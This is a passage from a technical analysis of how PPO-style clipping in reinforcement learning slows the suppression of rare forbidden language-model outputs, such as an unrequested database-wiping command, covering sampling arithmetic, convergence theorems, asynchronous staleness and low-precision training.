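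*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO-style training with and without *s* as a weight, keeping the clip in both. The learning curves mostly overlapped, as expected for ratios so close to 1. This supports the view that GSPO's clip is the part that matters.

*ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO throughout its multi-stage agent training. Several successors to GSPO shorten the unit again. *SSPO* (2025) works with parts of sentences and *HISPO* (2026) with segments of an answer, while *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines token and sequence ratios, partly because GSPO's tight clip may restrict updates too much. With a shorter unit, changes elsewhere in a long answer are less likely to switch off the penalty on a forbidden command.

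Zheng and colleagues' own variant, GSPO-token, keeps the clip on the whole answer but allows a separate advantage for each token. A developer who knew that the refund depended on "Yes" could apply the entire penalty to that token and none to "kettle" or "card", but the penalty would still disappear whenever the answer's average ratio fell below 0.9997.

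## Many iterations and an output that is rarely sampled

Extra epochs give a penalised sample no further push of its own once its ratio has passed the floor, but each new iteration sets a new floor 20% below the probability that the last one reached. If every iteration takes the output exactly to the floor, its probability after *k* iterations is

$$p_k = p_0\,(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With ε = 0.2, an output's probability falls from 1% to one in a million in 42 iterations. It takes 88 iterations with ε = 0.1 and 26 with ε = 0.3. A heavier penalty does not reduce these numbers, but 42 iterations are few in a run that lasts thousands. If the forbidden output appeared in every batch, the cap would matter little.

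But an output at one in a million rarely turns up in a batch.

### Waiting for the next occurrence

Let *N* be the number of relevant completions in each iteration, meaning answers to prompts that could draw out the forbidden output. An output with probability *p* appears in about *Np* of them, and the chance that it appears at least once is about 1 − e^(−*Np*). Suppose that one occurrence is enough to take the output to the floor. Five copies in the same batch then achieve no more than one, because they share a single ratio and a single floor. The average change in ln *p* per iteration is therefore

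$$-b\,\big(1-e^{-Np}\big), \qquad b = -\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

where *b* is the drop in ln *p* that one occurrence causes, about 0.22 for ε = 0.2.

While *p* is well above 1/*N*, nearly every batch contains the output, the bracket is close to 1, and the probability falls geometrically as before. Once *p* is well below 1/*N*, the bracket is close to *Np*, so the fall slows down as the output becomes rarer. Treating time as continuous gives

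$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -bN p^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{p} = \frac{1}{p_0} + bNt$$

After enough iterations, *p* is roughly 1/(0.22*Nt) regardless of its starting value. Halving *p* then requires doubling the total length of training.

If *N* = 1,000 and an output starts at a probability of 0.001, a batch contains it once on average. Lowering its probability to one in a million takes 31 cuts of 20%, each of which requires the output to appear in a batch. The first appearance takes about 1.6 iterations on average. Before the 31st, the probability is about 0.0000012 and the average wait is about 800 iterations. All 31 take about 4,050 iterations on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,350. The first 21, which lower the probability a hundredfold, take only about 440 of these iterations.

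Now suppose that each occurrence cuts the probability a hundredfold, as an unclipped heavy penalty might. The first occurrence lowers it to 0.00001. The second comes about 100 iterations later and lowers it to 0.0000001, well below the target. Reaching the target takes two occurrences and about 100 iterations, compared with 31 occurrences and 4,050 iterations with clipping.

| Target probability | Occurrences, 20% cut | Iterations, 20% cut | Occurrences, hundredfold cut | Iterations, hundredfold cut |
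|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11 | 48 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 21 | 440 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 31 | 4,050 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.0000001 | 42 | 47,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.00000001 | 52 | 438,000 | 3 | 10,100 |

With the 20% cut, each tenfold reduction in the target probability needs about ten times as many iterations. The hundredfold cut follows the same trend in larger jumps, so its advantage depends on where the last jump lands relative to the target. It is 40 times faster for a target of one in a million and about 460 times faster for one in ten million. If the starting probability varies, these differences average out, and the ratio of average times is ln 100 / 0.223, or about 21. The cap therefore multiplies the training time by a large constant, but in both cases the time grows in proportion to one over the target probability, however heavy the penalty.

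The formula also gives a rule of thumb. Under the 20% cap, the probability is about 4.5 divided by the number of relevant completions sampled so far in training. Reaching one in a million therefore takes about 4.5 million relevant completions. The step-by-step count gave slightly fewer because the 31st cut takes the probability just below the target. Real batches may contain few relevant completions. The mathematics experiments by Qi, Zhou and colleagues used 512 answers per batch. If a batch of that size covered many subjects and one prompt in 100 concerned databases, *N* would be about 5, and the probability would take about 800,000 iterations to fall from 0.001 to one in a million.

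### Imperfect floors, carry-over and drift

This calculation assumes that each occurrence lowers the output's probability exactly to the floor, that training on other outputs does not affect that probability, and that it does not rise between occurrences.

The first assumption is only approximately right, since a probability can fall below the floor. Qiang Liu shows that, for a single action considered alone, the best ratio is exactly 1 − ε only if the advantage is sometimes positive but negative on average. If the grader always penalises the output, any ratio below 1 − ε is just as good.

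The time needed is proportional to 1/*b*. If four epochs lower the ratio only to 0.862, as in the earlier two-action example, training takes about 1.5 times as long as it would if the ratio fell to 0.8. If overshoot lowers the ratio to 0.5 each time, training takes about a third as long as it would at 0.8.

A penalty that is strong enough at the start may also become too weak as the output gets rarer. PPO averages the gradient over the batch, so ten copies of the output among 1,000 answers produce ten times the gradient of one. A penalty just large enough to bring the ratio to the clipping floor when the output is at 1% would lower the ratio much less when only one copy appears. A heavier penalty restores the full 20% cut for a single copy, although optimisers such as Adam change how heavy it must be.

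Because the clip limits how far each update moves the ratio, a small mistaken reward can offset most of a large correct penalty. If every occurrence of the forbidden output moves the ratio to the edge of the clip range, a correct penalty lowers ln *p* by 0.223 and a mistaken reward raises it by 0.182, whether the scores are −100 and +1 or −1 and +1. If the grader mistakenly rewards the output in a tenth of its appearances, suppression takes about 22% longer. If the grader were wrong in more than about 55% of appearances, the output would on average become more common.

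#### Help from other outputs

Training on other outputs can lower the forbidden one's probability through shared weights, even in batches where it never appears. Let *u* be the resulting drop in ln *p* per iteration. Well below 1/*N*, the average change is −*bNp* − *u*, and the solution becomes

$$\frac{1}{p} = \left(\frac{1}{p_0} + \frac{bN}{u}\right)e^{ut} - \frac{bN}{u}$$

Even a carry-over of 0.1% per iteration speeds up suppression considerably. With *N* = 1,000 and a starting probability of 0.001, the probability falls to one in a million after about 1,700 iterations, instead of the 4,500 that the smooth formula gives without carry-over. It falls to one in a hundred million after about 6,100 instead of 448,000. The exponential term eventually dominates, so each further tenfold reduction takes a fixed number of iterations (about 2,300 here) rather than ten times as many as the last.

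It is much less certain how steady the carry-over would be. If it came only from penalties on similar wordings, it would fade as those wordings also became rare, and the whole family of wordings would follow the 1/*t* law together. Carry-over lasts only if it comes from outputs the model keeps producing, such as refusals that continue to score better than the alternatives.

#### Drift upwards

Other training can also raise the forbidden output's probability. A KL penalty towards the reference model would do so, and so might rewards for unrelated answers that share weights with it. If ln *p* rises by 0.001 per iteration from such causes, the probability stops falling when the rises balance the cuts:

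$$p \approx \frac{0.001}{bN}$$

With *N* = 1,000 and the 20% cut, the output's average probability is about 0.0000045. The output appears about once every 220 iterations, loses 20% of its probability, and regains it before the next appearance. Further training doesn't bring the average down to one in a million. With hundredfold cuts, the average would be about 0.0000002, which is 21 times lower.

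So when there is upward drift, the cap both lengthens training and raises the level at which the probability settles. The drift rate here is only an illustration. A developer would have to measure it for a particular output, which is difficult when the output almost never appears.

### Finding prompts that produce the output

A developer can shorten the wait by sampling prompts that make the output more likely. Suppose the model wipes the database 1% of the time on one prompt in 10,000, and never on the others. The average probability is one in a million. With 1,000 ordinary prompts per iteration, the output appears about once in 1,000 iterations. If the developer fills the batch with the triggering prompts, it appears about ten times in the first iteration.

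Once the command's probability on the eliciting prompts falls below about 0.001, some iterations again pass without a sample of it. Reducing that probability from 1% to one in a million takes about 4,700 iterations, compared with 42 if the command appeared in every batch. The average probability over ordinary prompts would then be one in ten billion, which would take about 45 million iterations to reach with ordinary sampling. With elicitation, the probability still falls as 1/*t*, but *Np* is 10,000 times larger.

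If the developer already knows the exact forbidden completion, the training program can insert it into every batch without waiting for the model to sample it. The program would include the probability that the old policy gives the completion and compute the ratio as usual. Under the assumptions above, the completion's probability would fall from 0.001 to one in a million in 31 iterations. The gradient would give the completion more weight than its actual frequency justifies, which is harmless if the aim is to remove it. But this approach targets only the inserted wording, so any other wordings would have to fall by carry-over.

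#### Evidence on rare outputs

Research on estimating very small probabilities gives some idea of how hard triggering prompts are to find. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.000000001, where they consider plain sampling infeasible. At the lower end, sampling 1,000 completions per iteration would produce the output once per million iterations on average. Their model always chooses its most probable token, so an output is rare because few inputs trigger it. This is closer to the database example, where the danger is concentrated in a few prompts, than to a case where every prompt has a small random chance of producing the output.

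One family of methods searches for inputs that trigger the target token, then corrects its estimate of the token's probability for how unusual those inputs are. This search would suit training because a developer could put the prompts it finds into a batch. For the rarest targets, however, it often finds no triggering input and the estimate is zero, so a developer who trusted the estimate would wrongly conclude that the output had gone.

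Earlier results made these searches look better. In two sets of results on small models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) reports average losses of 2.2 to 3.3 for the two input-search methods (lower is better). A method that works on the model's internal activations scored 3.8 and 4.9, and a constant guess scored 6.5 and 6.9. Parulekar and Liu object that the scoring first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which also corrected estimates of zero. A developer would not have the true probabilities for a truly rare output.

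The paper's own method also works on activations. It splits one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages that each keep a tenth of the candidates. At each stage, the program discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the others, and makes small changes to the copies. On models with one and four layers, the method had lower bias than the strongest earlier activation method and outperformed it. On a two-layer model, they performed about equally well. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, the earlier method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

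For a catastrophic output, overestimating the probability is usually safer than underestimating it. Both activation methods can help a developer check how rare an output has become, but neither produces a prompt that elicits it, so PPO gets no sample of it to penalise. All these experiments used very small models, so they don't show that either approach would work on a deployed one.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

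Several papers prove that versions of clipped PPO converge. In the simplest sampling model above, the forbidden output's probability also converges to zero, but at a rate of 1/*t*, so a convergence proof does not rule out very slow suppression.

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected reward approaches the best possible value in every state when the policy is a table of probabilities and the advantages are exact. The proof assumes that every action in every state appears in the training batches infinitely often. The 1/*t* law satisfies this assumption. Under the 20% cap, the expected number of occurrences grows as 4.5 × ln *t*, so the output appears about ten more times with every tenfold increase in the length of training. That number grows without limit, but so do the gaps between occurrences. The theorem gives no rate of convergence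 for this case.

The same paper has a second theorem, for policies built from two-layer neural networks, that does give a rate. Its variant of PPO computes an improved target policy by adjusting the probabilities directly, then fits the network to that target on uniformly sampled actions. The variant adjusts the probability of every action in each state it processes. Each step lowers the log-probability of a forbidden action with advantage *A* by roughly η|*A*|, where η is the step size, whether the action's probability is 0.1 or one in a billion. This removes the wait for the policy to sample the action, which dominates the sampling calculation. The method would be impractical for whole completions, because uniformly sampled tokens form gibberish.

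The bound on the gap in expected reward shrinks as 1/√*T* over *T* iterations. It applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last. A penalty of −100 and a target probability of one in a million correspond to a reward gap of 0.0001. Even if all the constants in the bound came to 1, it would ensure a gap that small only after 100 million iterations.

#### Whether the clip range changes only a constant

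Huang and colleagues conclude that the clip range affects only the constant in front of the convergence rate, which is correct within their proof. The clip range determines how many of the *K* steps in an iteration take effect. The first step always does because it starts at a ratio of 1, so the push on an action in one iteration is between one and *K* steps' worth, whatever the clip range is.

However, the proof uses smaller steps for longer planned runs, with step size proportional to 1/√*T* for the best rate. (One printed formula gives the rate as *T*^(−α) for steps of size *T*^(−α), but the paper's general theorem implies *T*^(−(1−α)), which is why α = 1/2 is the best choice.) In a run of 10,000 iterations with *K* = 4 and an advantage of −1, the four steps of 0.01 together lower the log-probability by about 0.04, far short of the 0.22 needed to reach the floor. In long enough runs the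 clip never takes effect, so its range can hardly influence the rate.

The sampling calculation supports the same conclusion in a different setting, where the clip takes effect in every iteration that contains the output. The clip range changes *b* but not the 1/*t* law. However, *b* differs by a factor of about 21 between a 20% cut and a hundredfold cut, which a developer with a fixed training budget would notice. If the output's probability also drifts upwards, *b* determines the level at which it settles.

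#### Small gradients and rare actions

*On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024) avoids many of the stronger assumptions. It assumes that probabilities change smoothly with the weights and that rewards are bounded. Its strongest result also requires the learning rates to have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. If the sampling and the advantage estimates are unbiased, the gradient of the expected reward then converges to zero. With bias, the gradient repeatedly comes within a distance of zero that depends on the size of the bias.

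A gradient near zero provides little information about a rare output, because the gradient is small whenever the output is rare. In the two-action example, it is proportional to |*A*|*p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.001 for a penalty of −1 and a compliance rate of one in 1,000. Jin and colleagues also leave open whether the points that PPO converges to are optimal.

Clipping changes the gradient, so the proof has to bound the resulting error. When steps are small, a ratio can leave the clip range only if the action's old probability is also small. Such actions contribute little to the average, so the error shrinks with the learning rate. The forbidden output is one of these rare actions. The error bound can hold even when clipping removes its gradient, so this reasoning doesn't show that the output will be suppressed.

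Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip*, argue that Huang's result has too many constants to interpret easily and that Jin's analysis covers a significantly simplified variant of PPO. In their own result, the remaining gap shrinks by a fixed fraction per iteration. They assume exact gradients, so the result does not depend on whether an output appears in a batch, and they add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy that gives every action a positive probability.

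Their strongest theorem uses the forward KL divergence, in which the reference policy's probabilities weight the average. That penalty becomes infinite as any action's probability goes to zero, so the policy that training converges to still produces the forbidden output. For two actions and a penalty weight of β, its final probability is approximately

$$p^* \approx \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{|R|+\beta}$$

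With β = 1 and a reference probability of 0.001, a score of −10 leaves the output at about 0.00009, far above the 0.000000045 that the usual reverse KL penalty would give. For reverse KL, the proof of fast convergence applies only once training is close to the optimum.

The convergence speed guaranteed by their proof also depends on rarity. In the proof, the squared gradient is at least a constant times the remaining gap, and this constant contains the square of the smallest action probability. If that probability falls from 0.001 to one in a million, the guaranteed speed falls by a factor of a million. Their step sizes are also small. With ε = 0.2, a single state, a largest advantage of 1 and a very weak penalty, the steps in one iteration can add up to only about 0.007. No log-probability can then change by more than about 0.015, so the clip never takes effect.

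*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* covers more of what practical PPO does, including a learned critic and repeated passes over a finite batch. It assumes that every relevant action has a probability of at least *p*_min, which is above zero. Removing the forbidden output completely would violate that assumption, and nearly removing it makes the guarantee nearly useless. One term in the error bound grows as 1/*p*_min² unless a tighter limit on the ratios can be verified. When *p*_min is one in a million, that factor is a trillion. A larger batch can reduce this term, but more iterations cannot.

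Another term contains the clip range ε as (1 + 1/ε)². Narrowing the range from 0.2 to 0.1 makes that term 3.4 times as large. Both terms also grow with the square of the largest advantage, so a penalty 100 times as large makes them 10,000 times as large. These are upper limits, and the error in actual training may be much smaller.

#### Slow progress without a clip

The 1/*t* law does not come from the clip. Ordinary policy gradient on a softmax policy has it too, even with exact gradients and no sampling. In the two-action example, each step lowers the log-odds of complying by 2η|*R*|*p*(1 − *p*), where *R* is the score for complying, because an action that the policy rarely takes contributes little to the expected reward. For small *p* this gives

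$$p \approx \frac{1}{2\eta|R|\,t}$$

With η|*R*| = 0.02, reaching a probability of one in a million takes about 25 million steps. A hundredfold heavier penalty does help here, cutting this to about 250,000 steps. If the ratio reaches the clip's floor every time the output is sampled, the constant 0.22 replaces the term that contains the penalty.

Softmax policies also learn slowly when the model almost always produces the forbidden output, because *p*(1 − *p*) is again tiny and an exact gradient step hardly moves the policy. According to *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026), softmax policies can have extremely flat regions of this kind, and Li and colleagues proved in 2023 that convergence can take exponentially long without a regulariser. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* proposes replacing the softmax with other functions, each paired with a matching regulariser. For one family of these functions,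 convergence is exponentially faster than for softmax with an entropy bonus.

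## What the lower clip does in language-model training

The calculation over many iterations assumed that each occurrence of a forbidden output brings its ratio down to the floor. In language-model training, whether it does depends mainly on how many gradient steps each batch gets and how old the samples are.

### How often the clip takes effect

The clip does nothing when training takes one gradient step per batch, provided the program computes the old and new probabilities identically. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on random rewards, describes such clipping as "enabled without taking effect". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, programs that take one step per sample can leave out the clipping code. In such a run, a heavier penalty lowers a forbidden output's probability further, subject only to the optimiser's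 limits.

Single-step training can also fail. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* reports GRPO runs with a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training was stable with two updates per batch, but with one, the reward rose and then collapsed, even with a weak KL penalty towards the reference model. The failure isn't universal, since DeepSeek trained *DeepSeekMath* with one update per round. But a developer who switches to single steps so that the clip doesn't limit heavy penalties may need another safeguard.

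Numerical differences between the program that generates the answers and the one that trains the model can still move ratios away from 1 at the first step. The standard verl recipe avoids this by recalculating the old probabilities with the training program. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) instead stores the probability the model used to pick each token, because a later recalculation may not reproduce it. The stored value is more faithful to how the token was sampled, but using it means the ratios can again differ from 1 at the first step.

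In published measurements, clipping is rare even when training takes several steps per batch. *Back to Basics* (2024), which studied training on human feedback, found that the clip affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average for every pairing of dataset and base model. Turning the clip off made little difference and, if anything, helped slightly. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports that clipping affected at most 2.9% of samples when GRPO reused each batch. In the Countdown experiments, GSPO, which clips whole answers, discarded 1.6% of tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, and changing the clip ranges didn't close the gap. If the same gap held on Countdown, GRPO would clip about one token in 6,000.

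The share also changes during a run. *DCPO* (2025) tracked it in four Qwen models. Under GRPO, it rose over training in the two smaller models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) and fell in the two larger ones (7 and 14 billion). Under DAPO, it rose in all four.

These averages are weak evidence about a forbidden token because they include many tokens that the clip can hardly affect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after about 60 steps. A penalty barely changes the probability of such tokens, and a reward cannot raise it by 20%. If the clip acted on 1% of all tokens and never on these, it would act on a fifth of the rest. A rare token with a heavy penalty is among those most likely to reach the floor.

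*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the total probability of bad answers under GRPO and shows theoretically that clipping leaves the main trend unchanged when steps are small compared with the clip range. This result describes an average over very many samples. A forbidden output that appears once in thousands of answers with a penalty of −100 gets a single large update, which violates the small-step assumption.

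### Stale samples in asynchronous training

The lower clip applies more often in asynchronous training. *FlashREINFORCE* defines policy lag as the number of updates the learner has made since the copy that wrote the answer, and policy drift as how far the learner's token probabilities have moved from that copy's. If each update lowers a forbidden token's probability by 4%, then after a lag of six updates the token's ratio is already 0.78, below the floor, when the learner receives it.

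The clip removes a penalty only after the token's probability has already fallen, but the loss still matters because a rare output appears in few samples. Each occurrence below the floor is wasted, so if half of them fall there, suppression needs about twice as many samples.

*AsyncWebRL* (2026), a paper on training agents that use websites, reports that staleness alone triggers the clip at many tokens and slows training substantially. The cause is that one ratio measures two things, the learner's movement since the copy wrote the answer and its movement during the current update. The paper's remedy is to separate them. Chen and colleagues use a correction of this type in their work on low-precision training. It multiplies the usual clipped objective by a weight:

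$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(a \mid s)},\ C\right)$$

Here π_sampler is the probability under the program that wrote the answer, π_old is the learner's probability at the start of the update, and *C* is typically 2. The clip applies only to the ratio of the current model's probability to π_old. If a forbidden token's probability fell 25% between the writing of the answer and the start of the update, its weight is 0.75 and its clipped ratio starts at 1. The penalty therefore starts at 75% of its normal strength and lasts until the probability has fallen by a further 20%.

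*LlamaRL* (2025) removes the floor instead. It multiplies the policy gradient by the ratio between the learner and the stale copy, and limits that ratio only from above. A penalised token is therefore still pushed in proportion to its ratio, however low the ratio falls. Above the limit, the push stays constant, whereas dual-clip PPO would remove it. *LlamaRL* reports that this one-sided limit worked better than PPO's clip in early tests.

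Other systems limit staleness through the batch. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) discards any answer whose lag exceeds a maximum, including any penalty attached to it. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) adjusts its limits using the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted samples the batch is equivalent to. One forbidden token hardly changes that number, so the limit applied to the token depends almost entirely on the rest of the batch.

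### What happens without the floor

Some experiments remove the clip entirely. On Countdown, GRPO with two updates per batch became unstable without it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports that plain REINFORCE collapsed on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, while versions with a clip range of 0.2 did not. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, remained stable for 300 steps without the clip. These runs removed both the upper and lower limits, so they don't show whether the lower one matters for stability.

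Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) find in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the lower clip keeps a model's outputs more varied, while the upper clip makes them less varied. Suppose a model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.95 and all the others share 0.05. An update rewards the preferred token and raises it to 0.97, leaving 0.03 for the others. If the others shrink in proportion, each has a ratio of 0.6. If one of them appears in the batch with a penalty, the lower clip blocks that penalty, which would otherwise make the token even rarer.

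The upper limit applies to increases in probability. If an update lowers the preferred token's probability from 0.95 to 0.93, the combined probability of the other tokens rises from 0.05 to 0.07, a ratio of 1.4, and the clip blocks any further reward for raising it.

For an idealised form of training called natural policy gradient, Park and colleagues derive the floor's contribution to the change in entropy at a state *s*. It is proportional to

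$$p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max(-A,0)\,\big(-\log \pi(a \mid s) - H\big)\ \middle|\ r < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\right]$$

where *p* is the probability that the model picks a token below the floor and *H* is the entropy at that state. The quantity −log π is a token's surprise, and entropy is the average surprise. The contribution is positive if the penalised tokens below the floor are more surprising than average, which is usual when one token dominates. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9, far above the entropy of such a state. The formula doesn't distinguish a useful rare token from a forbidden one, so part of the variety that the floor preserves may consist of outputs that a developer wants to remove.

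Language models usually give most of the probability to one token. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most probable token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 92% after 360 steps. The proofs cover one step on one sample, with a policy that stores a separate score for every token in every state. To test the effect in a real network, Park and colleagues copied a model partway through training, together with the optimiser's state, and took the next step with each combination of limits. The lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit reduced it by about 0.0015.

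They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with ε_low = 1.0, which removes the floor by setting it to zero. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts and the average accuracy over those attempts, with standard deviations across three runs.

| Setting | Solved at least once in 32 (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
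| No floor | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Training without a floor did not collapse in this setting. Removing the floor lowered the first score by 3.3 points, less than the spread between runs without a floor. Nearly two thirds of the drop came from one of the four benchmarks, where the scores without a floor varied by 14.4 points. The floor may help a little, but three runs are too few to establish that.

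DAPO, the method that popularised separate limits, raised only the upper one, ε_high. Park and colleagues note that the work building on DAPO also tuned only ε_high. One reason to leave ε_low alone, according to their theory, is that a larger value lets penalties push the probabilities of unlikely tokens further down. This narrows what the model samples and leaves it fewer alternatives to learn from.

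#### How much penalties drive training

*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that, in GRPO training on mathematics and reasoning problems, loosening the lower clip reduced performance and made entropy collapse faster, whereas loosening the upper clip improved performance. As the samples became staler, the clip acted on more tokens and training became less stable. Most tokens had negative advantages, and these tokens contributed most of the policy-gradient loss. *BAPO* attributes this partly to models writing longer answers to hard questions, which they more often get wrong.

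Xi and colleagues also warn that penalised tokens of very low probability can make gradients explode, because the logarithm of the probability goes to minus infinity. A token's rarity alone should not cause this, because training uses the gradient of the logarithm rather than its value. For a softmax, the length of that gradient with respect to the token scores never exceeds √2, and PPO also multiplies it by the ratio, which falls as training lowers the token's probability.

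BAPO adjusts both limits for each batch until rewarded tokens contribute a set share of the loss. Its floor ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 by default, according to Chen and colleagues. Each occurrence can lower a forbidden output's log-probability by at most 0.105 at a floor of 0.9, compared with 0.223 at 0.8, so suppression takes about twice as long. A batch full of wrong mathematics answers could therefore raise the floor and slow the removal of an unrelated dangerous command.

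Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the effect of penalties separately from that of rewards. At checkpoints during training, they measured whether the gradient from penalised samples made the finished model's answers more or less likely. In a method that trains only on unwanted answers, penalties consistently moved the model towards its final answers. In PPO and GRPO, they mainly offset the progress made by rewards and didn't guide the model towards a stable alternative. This suggests that the penalty removes a forbidden output, while rewards largely determine what replaces it.

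The paper interprets the opposing push as a way of sustaining exploration, which seems to conflict with BAPO's finding that extra penalties reduce variety. The difference may depend on which tokens are penalised. Xi and colleagues show that penalising a likely token spreads probability over the alternatives, while penalising an unlikely one concentrates it. They also found that very low ratios occur mostly on unlikely tokens, so loosening the lower clip mainly adds penalties that reduce variety.

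### When the floor lets bad outputs spread

All these experiments measured general performance or entropy, mostly on mathematics. None varied the floor and measured how quickly a rare harmful completion disappeared. Chen and colleagues come closest, reporting penalised outputs that became more common during training.

One experiment used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with an 8-bit number format (FP8) instead of the usual 16-bit one (BF16) to save time. After about 100 steps, the model began to produce answers full of garbled text. Only 6.64% of these high-entropy answers had a positive advantage, so training should have suppressed nearly all the rest, but the garbled answers became more common.

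Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the lower clip. The rounding errors in single probabilities were small, but dividing one probability by another made them 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. The errors often pushed a token's calculated ratio below 0.8 when its more precise ratio was still above 0.8, and the clip then discarded the penalty. Late in training, about 70% of this false clipping happened at the lower clip, and nearly 90% of the tokens affected there came from the high-entropy answers. Even with the most accurate 8-bit method, the overall share of tokens clipped was nearly four times that of 16-bit training.

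In a test of this explanation, lowering the floor from 0.8 to 0.6 eliminated the sudden rise in garbled answers. This is direct evidence that the floor can preserve outputs that training is meant to remove. However, the change also produced too many penalties elsewhere. Entropy levelled off early, and rewards and answer lengths stayed below those of 16-bit training.

Calibrated Clipping periodically sets the floor so that the clip acts on the same share of penalised tokens as in 16-bit training, then adjusts the upper limit to restore the balance between rewards and penalties. It raised the model's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks from 47.0 to 56.5 with one of the 8-bit methods, compared with 57.6 for 16-bit training.

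The floor may not fully explain the collapse. Chen and colleagues also tried CISPO, which keeps the gradient of clipped tokens and limits only their weight, and training still collapsed after about 300 steps. The garbled answers were also already frequent enough to affect whole batches, unlike a rare catastrophic command. An output that appears once in thousands of answers would have far fewer chances to spread, but false clipping would remove a larger share of its few penalties.

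### Arguments for and against a tight floor

The main argument for a tight lower clip is that penalties are often wrong, as when GRPO penalises the correct steps in a failed answer. The Countdown experiments show how harmful this can be. In them, LGPO replaced the clip by discarding answers in which the model was already very confident (a geometric mean token probability above 0.86), which kept single-step training stable. Training collapsed when the researchers put the penalised confident answers back and discarded only the rewarded ones. They suggest that the penalties eroded skills the model already had.

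The same protection could also prevent the penalty on a forbidden answer. Suppose a refund promise starts with "Yes" at a probability of 0.001 and every later token is nearly certain. Because only the first token is unlikely, the mean log-probability is about −6.9 divided by the number of tokens. For any such promise longer than 46 tokens, the mean is above LGPO's cut-off of −0.15, so LGPO would treat the answer as confident and discard the penalty.

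Large cuts made by mistake are also hard to undo. Suppose the grader wrongly penalises a useful token with a probability of 0.001. With a floor of 0.8, one penalty lowers it to 0.0008. If each rewarded occurrence raises the probability by 20%, two can restore it, which takes about 2,300 relevant completions on average. If a hundredfold cut instead lowers it to 0.00001, recovery takes 26 rewarded occurrences and about 600,000 completions, so most training runs would never bring the token back.

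For an output that is certain to be catastrophic, slow recovery from a penalty is an advantage. The floor protects against acting too strongly on a doubtful signal, but a command that wipes a customer's database and that nobody requested is clearly wrong. Applying the floor to it allows more occurrences during training and leaves the command more probable in the finished model. Using the same floor for a wrong arithmetic step and for the database command treats the two penalties as equally doubtful.

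The argument about variety is also weaker for rare forbidden outputs. A token with a probability of 0.001 contributes only about 0.007 to the entropy of its state, and removing it barely changes the other tokens' probabilities. Chen and colleagues' experiment loosened the floor for every penalised token, so its side effects don't show what would happen if a developer loosened it only for a few.

### A separate floor for flagged outputs

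A developer could lower the floor for samples that a grader has flagged as forbidden and keep the normal floor for all others. Chen and colleagues cite DISPO, a 2026 method by Karaman and colleagues, which similarly sets separate limits for correct and incorrect answers, although it was designed for mathematics.

The table shows how the number of relevant completions needed to reach a probability of one in a million depends on the floor. It uses the 1/*t* law and assumes that every occurrence lowers the ratio exactly to the floor.

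| Floor for flagged samples | Drop in ln *p* per occurrence | Relevant completions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 4.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.4 million |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 430,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 220,000 |

Lowering the floor has no effect if the penalty is too weak to push the ratio below the original floor. In the two-action example, four steps at the original penalty bring the ratio to 0.862 whether the floor is 0.8 or 0.1. With a penalty six times as large, the first step takes the ratio to 0.79. The 0.8 floor stops the push there, but without a floor, four steps bring the ratio to 0.49. The developer therefore has to raise the penalty and lower the floor together, and make sure reward limits or rescaling don't cancel the increase.

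False flags are the most obvious danger of a lower floor, because it makes each one more harmful. But flagged samples should be few enough to check. Reducing an output's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes 31 occurrences at a floor of 0.8, and fewer at a lower floor. A person or another grader could confirm each flag before the lower floor applies.

Flagging a whole answer would also expose its harmless tokens to larger cuts in probability. The lower floor should cover only the token that commits the model to the forbidden act, if the developer can identify it. A simpler rule would apply the lower floor only to flagged tokens with an old probability below, say, 0.1. Removing such a token completely would shift less than a tenth of the probability at that position. This rule would not help with a forbidden output that the model produces most of the time, but such an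 output appears in every batch, and its probability falls quickly even at the normal floor.

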